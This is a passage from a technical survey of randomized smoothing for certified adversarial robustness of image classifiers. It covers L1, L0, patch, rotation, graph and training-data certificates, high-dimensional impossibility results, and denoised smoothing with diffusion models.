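None of these proofs use the fact that an altered image is still an image, so every entry must stay between 0 and 1. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, a 2023 paper, uses this limit to give larger L1 certificates without new training or new noise. For example, with uniform noise and λ = 6.06, an attacker who could change a single entry by 4 would remove 33% of the cube. But no entry can change by more than 1, so the attacker has to spread the change over at least four entries, and the product above then gives a loss of 29%. The vote needed for a certificate at radius 4 therefore drops from 83% to 79%.

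### Splitting noise: L1 certificates without sampling

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, removed the sampling altogether. Their noise isn't added to the image. For each entry it draws a threshold between 0 and 2λ. If the threshold falls below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the entry with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If the threshold is 1 or more, the entry becomes ½, which carries no information. (With λ below ½, there are several cuts.)

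The noisy versions of two images differ at an entry only if the threshold lands between the two original values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). Summing these probabilities over all entries shows that the chance of the noisy images differing anywhere is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same bound as for uniform noise.

That sum is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single random number and add a fixed offset to it to get each threshold, wrapping round at 2λ. With 8-bit images, the random number has only about 2λ × 255 distinct values, so running f once for each value gives the exact vote, with no failure probability and no ceiling from sampling. At λ = 6.06, this takes about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.41 seconds per image, versus 13.44 for uniform noise.

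The same trick does not work with added uniform noise. Suppose an input has two entries, both receive the same random number, and f returns A when the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels when f compares the entries, so every noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) votes for A and no copy of (0.6, 0.4) does. A's share of the vote falls by 100 percentage points, but the L1 distance between the inputs is only 0.4, for which the bound at λ = 0.5 would allow a fall of at most 40.

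The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent at each L1 radius. The Laplace figures are from Yang and colleagues, and the others are from Levine and Feizi, who retrained the networks for uniform noise.

| Noise and training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Uniform | 71 | 58 | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Uniform, stability training | 71 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 27 |
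| Splitting | 72 | 63 | 51 | 43 | 34 |
| Splitting, stability training | 71 | 61 | 49 | 43 | 36 |

At moderate noise levels, most of splitting noise's gain over uniform noise comes from having no sampling error, but at high levels it comes mainly from the noisy images given to f. When λ is large, uniform noise turns most entries into values that could have come from any original value, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range, whereas with splitting noise it only has to ignore the value ½.

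Lin and colleagues reported much higher L1 figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing in April 2026, with 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0 on CIFAR-10. Like the method's L2 figures, these are not proven for the smoothed classifier.

### L0: deleting pixels

An L0 attacker may change a few pixels by any amount the image format allows, which makes adding noise to every pixel a poor defence. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the image instead. Each "noisy copy" keeps k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a symbol meaning "no information". This symbol should differ from every colour, so the network receives two numbers per pixel, which are s and 1 − s for a grey pixel of brightness s and two zeros for a hidden one.

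Suppose the attacker alters r pixels. A copy that keeps none of them looks the same before and after the attack, and f votes the same way. Of the C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, C(d − r, k) avoid all the altered ones. The chance that a copy keeps at least one altered pixel is therefore

$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k},$$

and no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. Class A is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half.

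An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With k = 45 and r = 8, a copy avoids all the altered pixels with probability

$$\frac{739}{784}\times\frac{738}{783}\times\cdots\times\frac{732}{777}\approx 0.62 .$$

So Δ is about 0.38, and a certificate for eight pixels needs a vote above 0.88. The network can often reach that, because 45 pixels, fewer than 6% of the image, are usually enough to recognize a digit. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify 12 pixels, because Δ then exceeds one half. The next table shows how k affects the result on MNIST. The median includes misclassified images, which are treated as having no certificate.

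| Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified pixels | Most that a unanimous vote certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels gave a certified median of 7 pixels and 78% accuracy, compared with 93% accuracy for the same network without smoothing. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a certified median of 16 pixels and 61% accuracy. Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier and had to change a median of 31 pixels before it erred or abstained, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The certified median for MNIST was about a quarter of the number of pixels this attack needed to change.

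Lee and colleagues used a different scheme for the same threat, in which each entry keeps its value with probability a and otherwise takes a different value at random. They derived the exact worst case by sorting all possible noisy images into groups within which the density ratio is constant, then filling the groups in order of that ratio until they hold the required share of the vote. For ImageNet-sized inputs the group sizes are enormous integers, and computing the vote needed for one radius and one value of a took about four days. The result can be reused for any classifier and any image of that size.

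With this certificate, ResNet-50 classified 53.8% of ImageNet images correctly and provably kept the same prediction when any one entry was changed. For changes to any two entries, the figure was 39.4%. Gaussian noise also gives an L0 certificate, since changing r entries by at most 1 each moves the image by at most √r in L2. The corresponding figures for Gaussian noise were 37.2% for one entry and 29.2% for two.

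Even an exact worst-case certificate can understate how robust a real network is. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of one or two pixels on black-and-white MNIST images. The smoothed classifier withstood all single-pixel changes on 95.4% of images, while the certificate covered 92.1%. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%.

Ablation did better than random replacement despite its simpler proof. Its median certificate was 8 pixels on MNIST, against 4 for random replacement, and 16 on ImageNet, against 1. That 1 refers to a single colour channel of one pixel, because Lee and colleagues counted channels separately on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute ablation's advantage to the fact that f can't distinguish genuine pixels from replaced ones under random replacement. They calculated that, for an ImageNet-sized input and when both methods need the same vote to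 certify one entry, an ablated copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original and a randomly replaced one about 51,000.

### Patches

A sticker on a road sign alters many pixels in a single area. Ablation that keeps scattered pixels handles this badly. If it keeps 75 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 85% of copies include some part of a 5 by 5 patch. In 2020 Levine and Feizi instead kept a contiguous strip, such as four neighbouring columns of the 32. A patch five columns wide touches only 8 of the 32 possible strips, or 25% of the copies, wherever it sits, even though each strip shows 128 pixels.

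There are so few strips that a program can run f on every one, a method called derandomized smoothing. The patch can take at most eight votes from A and add at most eight to a rival, so the prediction stays A if A leads by more than 16 votes. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified up to about 57.6% of test images, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. The best earlier certified defence certified 30.3%, with 47.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

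### Rotations and other image transformations

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, so the change is large in any Lp norm, but a single number, the angle, describes it. A smoothed classifier can therefore randomize the angle instead of the pixels. It rotates the image by random Gaussian angles with standard deviation σ and takes the vote. If an attacker has already rotated the image by an angle a, the total rotation has mean a instead of 0. The Gaussian theorem then applies in one dimension, and no rotation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can change the answer. With σ = 30° and 90% of the vote, this limit is 38°.

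The argument requires two successive rotations to equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. Adding a constant to every pixel's brightness meets the equivalent requirement, apart from clipping at black and white. Rotations of a digital image do not, because each rotation involves estimating new pixel values by interpolation, and the errors accumulate. In 2020 Fischer, Baader and Vechev dealt with this by bounding the interpolation error and also smoothing with pixel noise, so that the classifier tolerates an L2 change up to that bound.

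In 2021 Linyi Li and colleagues covered the range of angles differently, by certifying an L2 ball around the image at each of a dense series of angles and proving that the image stays within those balls between neighbouring angles. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against any rotation of up to 30° in either direction. This was among the first such results on images of that size.

### Sequences and graphs

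The discrete certificate of Lee and colleagues also applies to any sequence of fixed length whose elements come from a finite list. They tested it on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, each marking whether a chemical substructure is present. The certificate covers only substitutions. Inserting one element shifts every later element by one place, so the L0 distance can be as large as the sequence's length.

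In 2023 Huang, Marchant and colleagues, in *RS-Del*, used random deletion to protect malware detection against attackers who insert, delete or replace bytes in a program file. Each copy of the file loses most of its bytes at random, and the classifier's answers on the copies are counted as votes. As with ablation, an edit has no effect on copies that are missing the altered bytes. If each byte is deleted with probability 0.995, 128 replaced bytes all disappear with probability 0.53, so a vote above 97% certifies the answer. The classifier still reads about 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file. Huang and colleagues certified 91% accuracy against any 128 edits.

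An attacker can add links to a graph or remove them. Noise that flips every possible link between two nodes with the same small probability adds too many false links, because few of the possible links exist. A graph of 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible links, of which perhaps 8,000 exist, so flipping 1% at random adds some 45,000 false links, over five times as many as the real ones. In 2020 Bojchevski and colleagues used separate probabilities for removing and adding links, so that the noise can delete many real links while adding few false ones. They also grouped the possible outcomes so that the time to compute a certificate does not depend on the size of the graph, unlike the four-day computation for ImageNet.

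### Training data

An attacker who cannot change the input may still be able to corrupt the training data. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out that smoothing applies to any function, including one that takes a labelled training set and a test input and returns a class. Their method randomizes the training labels and certifies how many labels an attacker could have changed without altering the prediction for that test input.

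Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a simple bound. Changing r labels moves the distribution of noisy label sets by r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), and bringing the winner's share down from p_A to one half takes at least −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)). The prediction is therefore safe against r changed labels if

$$r<\frac{-\ln\big(4p_A(1-p_A)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

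When the winning class gets 99% of the vote, this certifies the prediction against 4 flipped labels at q = 0.3 and 19 at q = 0.4. The noise has to be heavy, and a classifier can stay accurate under it only if it learns from many examples.

Sampling would be impractical here because every vote would need a newly trained classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided it by using linear classifiers fitted by least squares. Such a classifier scores a test input with a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could bound the vote with a formula instead of training on each noisy set. Avoiding sampling also removes the ceiling on p_A. At q = 0.4, a vote share of 99.99% certifies the prediction against changes to up to 48 labels.

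*CRFL* (2021) adds noise to the model's weights instead of its inputs. It is designed for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and some may try to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. A limited number of malicious participants can shift the final weights only by a bounded amount, and the smoothed model gives the same prediction for any shift within that bound.

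In 2021 Levine and Feizi applied the counting argument for patches to training sets. They divided the training examples into separate groups by a fixed rule, trained one network on each group and let the networks vote. An inserted example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. On CIFAR-10 they certified at least half of the test images against nine inserted training images, whatever their content or labels.

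## 2020: proofs that certified radii shrink in high dimension

After the L2 results of 2019, many researchers expected smoothing to work equally well for L-infinity, where an attacker may change every entry of an image by a small amount. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) describes L-infinity as the most standard threat model for adversarial examples, usually with a limit of 8 or 16 levels out of 255. In early 2020, three groups working at the same time proved that the L-infinity radius smoothing can certify shrinks as the number of entries d grows, unless the noise grows too.

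### From an L2 ball to an L-infinity cube

Gaussian smoothing already gives an L-infinity certificate. If no entry changes by more than r, the L2 length of the change is at most r√d, and it reaches that length when every entry changes by exactly r. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore also certifies

$$R_\infty=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

The table shows what this requires. Its last column is the ImageNet figure divided by 3.81, the largest radius, in multiples of σ, that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

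| L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | L2 radius needed, ImageNet (d = 150,528) | Smallest possible σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

At σ = 1, smoothing cannot certify an ImageNet image against L-infinity changes of 8/255, even if every noisy copy gets the same class. That would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white. With σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at L2 radius 3.0, which protects those images against L-infinity changes of just under 2/255.

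Results are better on small images. On CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of test images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues had reached 60.8% by the same conversion, and the best method in the comparison that did not use smoothing reached 54.0%.

With Gaussian noise, R/√d is the largest L-infinity radius that can be certified from the vote alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote alone cannot certify any change with L2 length greater than R, and moving every entry by slightly more than R/√d is such a change. Certifying a larger L-infinity radius therefore requires different noise or more information about f.

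The same reasoning applies to the norms between L2 and L-infinity. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. For p above 2, a change of Lp size r has an L2 length of at most r·d^(1/2 − 1/p), so dividing a certified L2 radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p) gives a certified Lp radius. On ImageNet, this factor is about 20 for L4, compared with 388 for L-infinity.

### Noise drawn independently for each entry

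Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that certified radii shrink at least as fast under a large class of other noise distributions. They assume that the noise in each entry of an image is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. Their proof needs only a simple base classifier, which adds up the entries and compares the total with a threshold.

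Suppose this classifier returns A when the total is low and B when it is high. If the attacker adds r to every entry, the total rises by dr. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent draws partly cancel. For an ImageNet-sized image with σ = 1, an attack of 8/255 raises the total by about 4,700, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 388.

To turn this into a bound, write S for the sum of the noise entries, and set the threshold a distance t above the total of x, so that P(S ≤ t) = p_A. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean. Since S is symmetric, half of its large deviations are upward, which gives

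$$1-p_A=P(S>t)\le\frac{d\sigma^2}{2t^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(1-p_A)}} .$$

The attack moves the centre of the noisy totals up to the threshold when dr = t. At that point A has only half the vote. No certificate based on the vote alone can therefore exceed r = t/d. The attack has L-infinity size r and Lp size r·d^(1/p), so for every p,

$$R_p\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)}}\cdot\frac{1}{d^{1/2-1/p}} .$$

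The bound shrinks with d at the same rate as the Gaussian certificate, but its constant is larger. For a 99% vote, the bound on the L-infinity radius is 7.1σ/√d, while the Gaussian certificate gives 2.33σ/√d. Most of this gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold even for very unusual distributions. If the distribution of each entry stays fixed while d grows, the central limit theorem makes S nearly Gaussian. Then t approaches σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the limit on the L-infinity radius approaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. So for large images, no fixed noise distribution of this kind can do noticeably better than Gaussian noise with the same σ.

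Kumar and colleagues also proved a sharper bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density decays exponentially in a power of the distance from zero. This family includes Laplace and ordinary Gaussian noise. For Lp norms with p of 2 or more, ordinary Gaussian noise is the best choice in the family, up to a constant factor. Hayes derived certificates for general Lp norms from divergences between noise distributions and also found that, in high dimension, the radius vanishes as p rises.

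Noise spread evenly over a cube, which worked best against L1 attacks, is nearly useless against L-infinity attacks. Kumar and colleagues proved that the Lp radius it certifies shrinks like 1/d^(1 − 1/p), which is 1/d for L-infinity. This follows from the overlap argument for uniform noise. When every entry moves by r, the shifted cube of half-width λ overlaps only a share (1 − r/2λ)^d of the original. Even an exactly unanimous vote is safe only while that share exceeds one half, which limits r to about 1.39λ/d, or 2.4σ/d. For an ImageNet image with σ = 1, that is about 0.004 of one level out of 255, while Gaussian noise with 100,000 copies can certify up to 2.5 levels.

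For noise spread evenly over an L1 ball of fixed radius in d dimensions, the proofs give certified radii that shrink like 1/d. Part of that decline occurs simply because the typical noise in each coordinate also shrinks like 1/d.

### Any noise distribution

Independent draws are a real restriction, since noise could have a pattern that hides a uniform brightening. Blum and colleagues allowed any distribution that is the same for every input. They asked how large the noise must be if it is to certify an L-infinity radius r for every possible base classifier whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a gap m. Their answer is that the variance, averaged over the entries, must be at least

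$$\frac{r^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-m}{m^2}.$$

The proof starts from the overlap between the noise and a shifted copy of it. If the shift lowered some event's probability by more than m, one could build a classifier with a gap above m at x and a tie at the shifted input. So the shift cannot change any event's probability by more than m.

Along one direction, the noise falls on a line that can be cut into intervals as wide as the shift. Moving by one interval can change the probability only a little, and intervals far from the centre have almost none. So no interval can have probability greater than m, and when m is small the noise has to spread over many intervals.

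Defending against an attack in a single direction would take little noise, but the attacker can choose among many directions. Blum and colleagues found at least d/2 that are perpendicular to one another and point at corners of a cube. With two entries, for example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and repeating the pattern gives larger sets. Each such attack has L-infinity size r and an L2 length of at least r√(d/2). The noise has to be wide along all of these directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem the variances add.

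They then repeatedly removed the noisiest entry and reapplied the argument, showing that at least 99% of the entries need a variance that grows in proportion to d. If the entries are independent, their distribution must also have heavy tails, meaning it often produces very large values. Gaussian noise needs a variance of the same order, so they call dividing the L2 radius by √d an almost optimal method. Uniform noise would need a variance that grows with d².

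Blum and colleagues conclude that as images grow, the noise will eventually swamp the pixels, whose values stay between 0 and 255. But to certify a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with a vote of 75% to 25%, their inequality requires an average standard deviation of only about 0.6 of the black-to-white range, which ImageNet classifiers can tolerate to some extent. Gaussian noise would need 18 times the range. They did not try to optimize the constant, so the theorem establishes how the noise grows but leaves a thirtyfold gap between its minimum and the Gaussian requirement at this image size.

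Noise of that size is also only indirect evidence against smoothing, as Yang and colleagues objected, because the theorem does not address whether a classifier could still work under it. Their own theorem includes a requirement about accuracy. It also lets the noise distribution change freely from one input to the next. They call a scheme useful at radius r if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** Any event with probability at least ½ + s under the noise around x has probability at least ½ under the noise around every input within r of x.
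- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs a distance of 1 or more apart, some event differs in probability by at least ℓ between their noise distributions.

If s/ℓ is below a certain constant and p is above 2, then r is at most a constant times d^(−(1/2 − 1/p)). In L-infinity, this bound again scales as 1/√d, which Gaussian noise matches up to a constant.

The proof treats smoothing as a map that sends each image to a noise distribution. Robustness requires nearby images to have similar distributions, and accuracy requires distant images to have different ones. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability of any event. In L-infinity, moving each of an image's d entries up or down by 1 according to a coin toss always produces a combined move of size 1. In the space of distributions, d steps of size 1 combined with random signs produce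 a move whose average size is at least of order √d. Any map from the first space to the second must therefore distort some distances by a factor of order √d, which limits the certified radius.

The theorem's most important hypothesis is that the robustness condition holds for every event, that is, for every base classifier with a given vote. A method that learns more about f than its class probabilities can avoid the theorem's limit, and researchers have pursued several such methods since 2020. Choosing the noise separately for each image does not avoid the limit by itself, because the theorem already allows it. Yang and colleagues proved the result for two classes and left open whether using many classes could avoid the limit, though the result also applies to the usual certificates, which bound each class separately. The condition on s/ℓ restricts the theorem to votes not too far above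 one half. None of these proofs apply to certificates computed from the network itself.

Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild because it requires only that some classifier can tell distant inputs apart. In L-infinity, however, two images are a distance of 1 apart if a single entry changes from black to white, so the condition requires every such change to remain detectable under the noise. Classifying photographs rarely requires that, and even less so when the photographs are larger.

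### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues had already addressed, in 2019, the worry that a certified radius of 0.5 seems less impressive on a large image than on a small one. They argued that a larger image can tolerate a larger σ. As an example, they showed a photograph of a hummingbird at two sizes with the same noise, σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognize at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

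They also proved a version of this claim. A smoothed classifier for k by k images with noise level σ can be adapted to 2k by 2k images by adding noise of level 2σ, averaging each 2 by 2 block into one pixel and running the old base classifier on the result. The average of four independent draws with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation σ, so the base classifier receives the same noise as before and the vote is the same. But the noise level on the large image is 2σ, so its certified L2 radius is twice as large.

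The doubled L2 radius corresponds to the same visible change, because brightening the whole picture by one level changes four times as many entries in the larger image and so has twice the L2 length. The L-infinity radius stays the same, since the L2 radius and √d have both doubled. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' bound, which is proportional to σ. It is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' result, because averaging makes single-entry differences harder to detect as the image grows, and their accuracy condition eventually fails.

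An experiment by Blum and colleagues fits this account. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius were similar at all three sizes. But enlarging an image only repeats or blends its existing pixels, so this is the most favourable case for the argument.

Kumar and colleagues answered the argument by comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many entries. If size were all that mattered, ImageNet images should tolerate seven times as much noise. The results of Cohen and colleagues show a much smaller advantage. At σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered images was 47% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on ImageNet, and certified accuracy at L2 radius 1.5 was 14% and 26%, respectively. For L1, Yang and colleagues also found that the radii with useful certified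 accuracy were of the same order on both datasets.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, and many of them differ only in fine detail that averaging would remove. Cohen and colleagues' argument holds for the same task at a higher resolution, but larger datasets usually bring harder tasks.

### Does the L2 radius shrink too?

In *Completing the Picture*, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) extended the negative results to L2 for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. They summarize the result as a radius that scales like 1/√d. This seems to contradict the Gaussian certificate, which gives a radius of 2.33σ for a 99% vote at any image size.

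The full bound resolves the conflict. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write it as

$$R<\frac{5}{\sqrt d}\;\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right),$$

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the length that the noise vector stays below with probability p. That length also depends on d. As Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, point out, Gaussian noise in high dimension lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d. Putting σ√d into the bound cancels the √d and leaves about 5σ.

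With σ = 0.5, the bound is about 2.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is looser than the sampling limit of 3.81σ.

The 1/√d decline appears only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as images grow, so σ must shrink like 1/√d. Xia and colleagues plot the bound with σ = 1/√d, and that choice produces the falling curve. At fixed σ, the L2 radius from Gaussian smoothing does not vanish in high dimension.

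The amount of noise the base classifier f can withstand limits the certified radius. Sampling caps the radius at a fixed multiple of σ, so a much larger radius requires a much larger σ at which f still gives the right class most of the time. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the evidence for the class survives the noise, which the number of pixels alone does not determine.

### Lowering the dimension

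Blum and colleagues suggested that a classifier might get around their theorem by smoothing over only a photograph's meaningful degrees of freedom, if these are far fewer than its pixels. They proposed using principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most) or an autoencoder. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) found much theory about the problem of dimension but little work on solving it. They singled out two attempts, one that draws extra information about f from a second noise distribution and the projected smoothing of Pfrommer and colleagues (2023).

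Projected smoothing first reduces an image x to k numbers, Px, by keeping its components along k perpendicular directions that capture most of the variation in the data. It then adds the Gaussian noise to these k numbers and takes the vote as usual. An attack δ affects the result only through Pδ, so the prediction is safe whenever

$$\|P\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The certified region is a ball in the k directions that the projection keeps and is unbounded in the d − k directions that it discards, so its volume can be much larger than that of an ordinary L2 ball. Pfrommer and colleagues emphasize this gain. Smoothing in fewer dimensions can also reduce computation.

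The method assumes that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional set, so the discarded directions hardly affect the class. But an attacker can still perturb the image along the kept directions, where the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius grows only if the projection lets f tolerate more noise or classify noisy copies more consistently.

For L-infinity, the projection helps less than you would expect from its k dimensions. If one of the kept directions spreads evenly over the whole image, as overall brightness does, then changing every entry by r along it produces a projected change of length r√d, the same as without the projection. Averaging 2 by 2 blocks is a projection of this kind, and it also left the L-infinity radius unchanged.

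Xia and colleagues instead split the image into two smaller ones, keeping all the pixels. Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing (unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name), assigns the pixels of each 2 by 2 block to two sub-images in a fixed pattern, so that each sub-image is a coarser version of the same picture. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each sub-image, and the method predicts the class with the highest combined share of votes.

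Let p and q be the shares that class A gets on the two sub-images, and let a and b be the L2 lengths of the attack on each. By the half-space argument, with the remaining votes all going to one rival, A's combined share after the attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac a\sigma\right)+\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac b\sigma\right).$$

A wins as long as this sum exceeds 1. Since Φ(u) + Φ(v) exceeds 1 exactly when u + v is positive, the condition is that a + b is less than σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)). The whole attack has length √(a² + b²), and for a given length a + b is largest when a and b are equal. The certified radius is therefore

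$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\Phi^{-1}(q)\Big).$$

If A has 90% of the vote on both sub-images, the radius is 1.81σ, compared with 1.28σ for ordinary smoothing with a 90% vote. Xia and colleagues report substantial gains in both accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They present the method as slowing the radius's decline with dimension, from a rate of 1/√d to 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-images with m and n entries. With Gaussian noise at fixed σ and two equal halves, the dimension cancels here as well, and the upper limit rises by a constant factor of √2, from about 5σ to about 7σ, at every image size.

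That factor depends on neighbouring pixels being redundant enough that each classifier does as well with half the pixels as an ordinary one does with all of them. If the two sub-images were identical, ordinary smoothing could obtain the same gain by adding noise of level √2σ to the full image and averaging each pair of matching pixels, which would bring the noise back down to σ. With the same 90% vote, it would certify a radius of √2 × 1.28σ, which is again 1.81σ. On real photographs the two halves are only similar, so which method does better depends on how effectively trained networks use the pixels they get.

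## From 2020: denoisers and diffusion models for classifiers already trained

Training on noisy images doesn't help when a network is too expensive to retrain or when a commercial service keeps its model secret. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and placed a denoiser in front of it. Two years later, researchers replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf image generator, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at L2 radius 0.5 rose to 71%.

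### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Write D for the denoiser and h for the fixed classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(h(D(x+\delta))=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The existing proof of the certificate still applies, because D followed by h is another base classifier f. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and so shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

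Stronger attacks had broken several earlier defences that used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added.

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two losses. The first is the mean squared error, which asks for the original pixels back:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=E\,\|D(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2 .$$

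The second, the stability loss, asks h to give the denoised image the same class as the clean one. If H_c is the score that h gives to class c, then

$$L_{\text{stab}}=E\big[-\log H_{h(x)}(D(x+\delta))\big].$$

Neither loss uses the true labels. The stability loss left strange artefacts in the pictures but usually led to higher certified accuracy. However, training with it requires computing gradients through h. When h was secret, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against stand-in classifiers, and it transferred well to h. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10.

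| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Denoiser, classifier secret | 48 | 31 | 12 | 45 | 20 | 13 |
| Denoiser, classifier known | 50 | 33 | 14 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Trained on noise, no denoiser | 62 | 52 | 39 | 59 | 45 | 21 |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser matched to a known classifier worked almost as well as training the classifier on noise. On ImageNet it fell well short, especially at larger radii. Each noise level needed its own denoiser. Training one for ImageNet with the squared error took about nine hours on four V100 graphics cards, and fine-tuning it with the stability loss took another 36 to 42 hours.

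Salman and colleagues then certified predictions from four commercial image services, run by Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about their models. They used 100 ImageNet images and σ = 0.25. On all four services, smoothing with either kind of denoiser certified more images than smoothing alone, and the denoisers fine-tuned for stability generally did best. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37. Raising that limit to 0.80 would take 10,000 requests per image.

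### A diffusion model as a one-step denoiser

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to recover images mixed with many different amounts of Gaussian noise. To create a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In 2021 Lee used one for denoised smoothing and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, less than training on noise had achieved in 2019, probably because the diffusion models of the time were too weak. In 2022, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the idea with better models.

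The only technical step is to match the two kinds of noise. At time step t, a diffusion model expects an input of the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,Z,\qquad Z\sim N(0,I),$$

where a, the cumulative signal fraction, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σZ instead. Multiplying this by √a gives √a x + √a σZ, which has the right amount of signal. The noise matches as well if aσ² = 1 − a, that is, if

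$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{a},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Since a falls steadily with t, each σ corresponds to one time step. The program scales the noisy copy by √a, runs the diffusion model once at that step and passes its estimate of the clean image to the classifier. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so a noise level of σ enters the formula as 2σ. The usual levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 therefore give a = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and one diffusion model handles all three.

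For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a public classifier of 305 million parameters that gets 88.6% of ordinary test images right. In 2022, without training either model, they certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result and 33% for the denoisers of 2020. At radius 3.0, however, they certified only 13.1%, while one ensemble trained specifically for smoothing certified 23.4%.

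### Denoiser, classifier and extra data

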